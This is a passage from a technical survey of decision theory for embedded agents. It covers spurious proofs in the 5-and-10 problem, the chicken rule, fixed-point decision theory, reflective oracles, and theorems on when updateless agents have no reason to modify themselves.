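Some failures carry over as well. In the 5-and-10 problem, let p(k) be the statement that if agent Aₖ takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0. Aₖ looks for a proof of p(k) of at most k characters, and takes the 5 if it finds one and the 10 otherwise. Finding a proof makes the agent take the 5, which makes p(k) true, so S proves □ₖp(k) ⇒ p(k) for every k. By Critch's theorem, p(k) is true for all large k, and the agent takes the 5. If k is very small, the agent finds no proof and takes the 10.

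Searching for proofs also takes a lot of computation. An alphabet of 50 symbols has about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, and many useful proofs are longer than that. Critch limits the length of the proofs but not the time it takes to find them.

The chicken rule has a version that needs neither an oracle nor a limit chosen in advance. The agent considers each action a in turn and goes through the proofs in S in order of length:

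- If it finds a proof of A() ≠ a, it takes a at once.
- If it finds a proof of A() = a ⇒ U() = u, it finishes checking proofs of that length, records u and moves on to the next action.

After considering the last action, the agent takes the one with the highest recorded utility. Suppose the shortest proof of any outcome for an action a has n characters. If S also had a proof of A() ≠ a of at most n characters, the agent would find it, and the rule would make it take a. S could then prove A() = a by tracing this run, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent and proves some outcome for every action, the agent halts without triggering the rule. In Nesov's finite version of the rule, the programmer had to know in advance how long the useful proofs were.

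The utility the agent records can still be wrong. Suppose S has a proof of 1,000 characters that action a yields 0 and a proof of 5,000 characters that it yields 10. Together they refute the action in a little over 6,000 characters, but the agent stops at 1,000 and records 0. It could keep looking for refutations after finding an outcome, but it doesn't know how far it would have to look.

### Conditioning on one's own action

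An agent that assigns probabilities to logical statements can ask what utility to expect given that its algorithm returns a. The usual formula for conditional expectation is

E[U | A = a] = Σ u · P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a),

where the sum is over the possible utilities u.

In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the agent knows the code of the world and gives probability 0.001 to taking the 10. The formula gives 10 · 0.001/0.001 = 10, which is correct. But if the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, the formula gives the undefined value 0/0. If its code treats undefined values as 0, the agent takes the 5, so its certainty was justified. This is the spurious-proof problem again, with an event of probability zero in place of a refuted assumption. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent with too much information about its own beliefs may become certain in this way by computing its expected utilities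 and deducing that it won't take certain actions.

The natural counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability zero. However, Benson-Tilsen warns that in a framework developed by Paul Christiano and others, this rule may only give the action an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. An agent in that framework can have beliefs about its own probabilities without contradiction because it knows them only approximately. If it assigns an action probability 0, it is certain that this probability is below 0.1, below 0.01 and so on, but not necessarily that it is exactly 0. It can believe that the probability is infinitesimal, in which case the rule doesn't apply. The probability is still 0 in ordinary numbers, so the formula still gives 0/0.

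### Random exploration

We can give every action a substantial probability by making the agent explore, that is, sometimes act at random. Exploration works in the 5-and-10 problem, but it can change a problem that contains copies of the agent.

In this example, identical programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each copy does what its program recommends 99% of the time and the opposite 1% of the time. The table gives the expected payoff of each action for an agent that knows its own recommendation.

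| Random bits | Recommendation | If it cooperates | If it defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Cooperate | 1.98 | 2.98 |
| Separate | Defect | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Shared | Either | 2 | 1 |

If the copies use separate random bits, the agent's expected payoff is always higher by 1 for defecting than for cooperating, because departing from its own recommendation gives it no evidence about whether the other copy has done so too. An agent that maximizes these expectations therefore ends up recommending defection. If the copies share random bits, they always act alike, and cooperating is better.

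An agent with separate random bits can still favour cooperation while it is unsure what its program recommends. Suppose it thinks both recommendations are equally likely. If it cooperates, there is a 99% chance that its program recommends cooperation, so the other copy very probably cooperates too. The expected payoffs are about 1.96 for cooperating and 1.04 for defecting. The advantage of cooperating disappears as the agent learns what its program recommends. Separate random bits also allow payoffs of 3 and 0, which were impossible in the original problem.

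### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

In Abram Demski's FixDT (fixed-point decision theory), an agent chooses a belief about what it will do, and its action follows from that belief. The agent has a function b that describes how the world responds to its beliefs. It thinks that if it believed the probabilities p, the actual probabilities would be b(p). It can only adopt beliefs that are still right once it holds them, so p must equal b(p). If there are several fixed points, it picks the one with the highest expected utility. Demski credits these ideas mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

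For example, suppose a robot chooses between $5 and $10, and let p be the probability it assigns to taking the $10. Its arm has two switches, each of which closes independently with probability p. The arm takes the $10 if both switches close and the $5 otherwise, so b(p) = p². The equation p = p² has two solutions, 0 and 1. The robot expects $5 if it settles on 0 and $10 if it settles on 1, so it settles on 1 and takes the $10.

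The belief "I will take the $5" is also self-fulfilling, much like a spurious proof, but FixDT compares the self-fulfilling beliefs before the agent adopts one. It evaluates each belief using the probabilities the agent would have if it held that belief, so it never has to condition on an event of probability zero.

If b can jump, it may have no fixed point. Suppose the arm takes the $10 if p is below ½ and the $5 otherwise. Then b(p) is 1 when p is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so it never equals p. If b instead falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p goes from 0.49 to 0.51, it has a fixed point at ½. Any continuous b for a single probability has a fixed point, because b(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to joint probabilities for several statements. The equation x = 3 − x from earlier has no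 solution among the actions 1 and 2, but an agent can still be right about such a case if it gives each action probability ½ and then acts at random with those probabilities.

Continuity guarantees that a self-consistent belief exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a good one exists or that the agent can learn it. If the robot starts with p = 0.99 and revises p to match how often it takes the $10, p falls to about 0.98, then 0.96, then 0.92. After nine revisions it is below 0.01. The good fixed point repels nearby beliefs, and the bad one attracts them. Demski expects that agents can learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones.

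A false theory can also keep the robot from finding the good fixed point. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to the true function p² and the false function p/2. Their average has only one fixed point, at 0. Both functions predict 0 there, so no observation at 0 can show that one of them is wrong.

Rewiring the arm to take the $10 when at least one switch closes would help, because b(p) would then be 1 − (1 − p)², which attracts beliefs towards 1. But the engineer who designs the wiring would have to know which action is better. Demski objects that this gives part of the decision to the arm, and that one might as well let the arm make the whole decision.

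### Agents that predict themselves with reflective oracles

A reflective oracle answers questions about random programs that can use the same oracle. In the definition given by Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a question names a program, an input and a threshold p. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (If the program might run forever, the oracle acts as if the missing probability were divided between the outputs 0 and 1 in some fixed way.)

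The random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Reflective oracles exist, and some are limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate their answers ever more closely, though we may have no way of telling how close it has come. Kusum's own theorems cover how well an ideal predictor with such an oracle performs, not how an agent should choose.

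These oracles help agents learn about each other. A Bayesian agent's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if its hypotheses include the truth, which is hard to arrange when the truth includes other agents as complex as itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives a class of environments that contains the optimal agents for that class. Bayesian agents may still play badly in an unknown environment, but some agents that explore more converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a little by changing strategy alone. One such agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it for a while before picking again. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves a version with limit-computable strategies that work in every computable game.

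These theorems are about outcomes, which can be worse than those UDT is meant to achieve. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of an agent, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each a payoff of 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 2.

An agent can choose more like UDT by fixing the oracle's answers about the agent at "action 1", running the world, and repeating this for action 2. The choice and the prediction then change together if Omega asks the oracle about the agent's own program. But if Omega asks about an equivalent program with different code, such as `agent2`, the prediction stays the same and the agent takes both boxes. Substituting actions for calls to A failed in the same way.

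Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can cooperate with an identical copy. If the agents' hypotheses include the truth, their play converges to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each agent responds almost optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are. The paper uses reflective oracles to build agents that meet this condition. This theorem, too, is about how agents play and doesn't address whether they would change themselves.

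*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies a similar agent based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. This agent assigns every finite history of actions and observations a positive probability, so it can always condition on its next action. Wyeth leaves open what happens if the probability gets very close to zero, for instance after the agent reads its own source code.

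An agent that predicts its own future actions may also distrust itself. In Wyeth's example, an agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island but isn't certain that it will swim once it is in the water. If reaching the island is worth 10, staying put 5 and drowning −100, the agent jumps in only if it thinks the probability that it will swim is above about 95%. If it never jumps in, it never finds out that it would have swum. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

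### When an updateless agent has no reason to modify itself

None of these results shows whether an agent would keep its decision procedure if it could rewrite itself. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this is unclear for the version of AIXI with reflective oracles, because it already has unlimited computing power.

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that use proofs. To approve a successor that acts on what S proves, the agent would like to know that whatever S proves is true, but S can't prove this in general. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their results, which they call sketches, are all about stability.

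In this model, some actions are self-modifying, so they also force the agent to respond in a certain way to other observations. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the program unchanged. The model also assumes that every policy involving self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it.

The first theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that the agent expects the same utility from any two policies with the same outward behaviour. The agent then never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, since it expects just as much from a policy that behaves the same way without self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every action, so the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

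UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, so it sometimes does have a reason to modify itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets having done so, and presses again. It knows which press it is making and gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. As in the earlier choice between $10 and $20, it may settle for the worse option, red, because it doubts that its other press will be green. But if it could press green and also modify itself so that its second press had to be green, it would expect $10.

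The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. Together with the fairness assumption, this implies that UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. But the agent then trusts itself because the theorem assumes its decisions are good, not because it has reasoned about how it makes them.

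The third theorem replaces this with five assumptions:

- **Limited modification:** Each self-modifying action changes one response to one other observation and can't install further self-modifications.
- **Fairness:** A self-modifying action is worth the same as its outwardly identical counterpart, given that the agent would already respond in the new way.
- **Faith in the maximum:** The agent expects at least the value of the best pair of actions if it knows only that its second action will come from the best pair, without knowing which action that is.
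- **Coordination:** The agent is certain that the second action that looks best on its own is also part of the best pair.
- **Self-knowledge:** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will do.

Suppose a morning action would rewrite the agent's evening response. By fairness, that action is worth the same as an ordinary morning action followed by the new response. This pair is worth no more than the best pair whose morning action is ordinary. By faith in the maximum, the agent expects at least this much from some ordinary morning action if its evening response will be the one in that best pair. Coordination and self-knowledge imply that it will be, because UDT 1.0 chooses that response without being rewritten. So the agent has no reason to rewrite it.

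The faith assumption is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. The theorem also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, and they would like to treat this requirement more carefully.

Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the first theorem, the expected utilities come from the agent's own beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes taking the $10 pays nothing can meet the fairness assumption, take the $5 and see no reason to change itself. The theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an agent might still rewrite itself when it expects to do equally well either way.

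### Updateless agents that haven't finished thinking

These theorems don't describe an agent that works out its beliefs over time. Demski and colleagues want to use a variant of logical induction to model such an agent, but a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. An updateless agent that acted on those probabilities could commit itself to bad policies.

A version of counterfactual mugging illustrates the desired behavior. The agent loses $10 on heads and can gain $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega bases its prediction on what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should pay if its updated probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses it saw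 and always pay.

Demski and colleagues want agents to treat the results of their own calculations the same way, but haven't worked out what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They suggest using the agent's complete set of beliefs at each moment. A statement describing all those beliefs is much longer than any statement the agent has assigned a probability to, so they use an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat to extend the probabilities to such long statements. They conjecture that further consistency conditions would make a version of UDT 1.0 work in this setting. Wyeth expects a proper treatment to be hard to find because it seems to involve much of computational complexity theory. The best proposals so far outperform every polynomial-time method, but take exponential time themselves.
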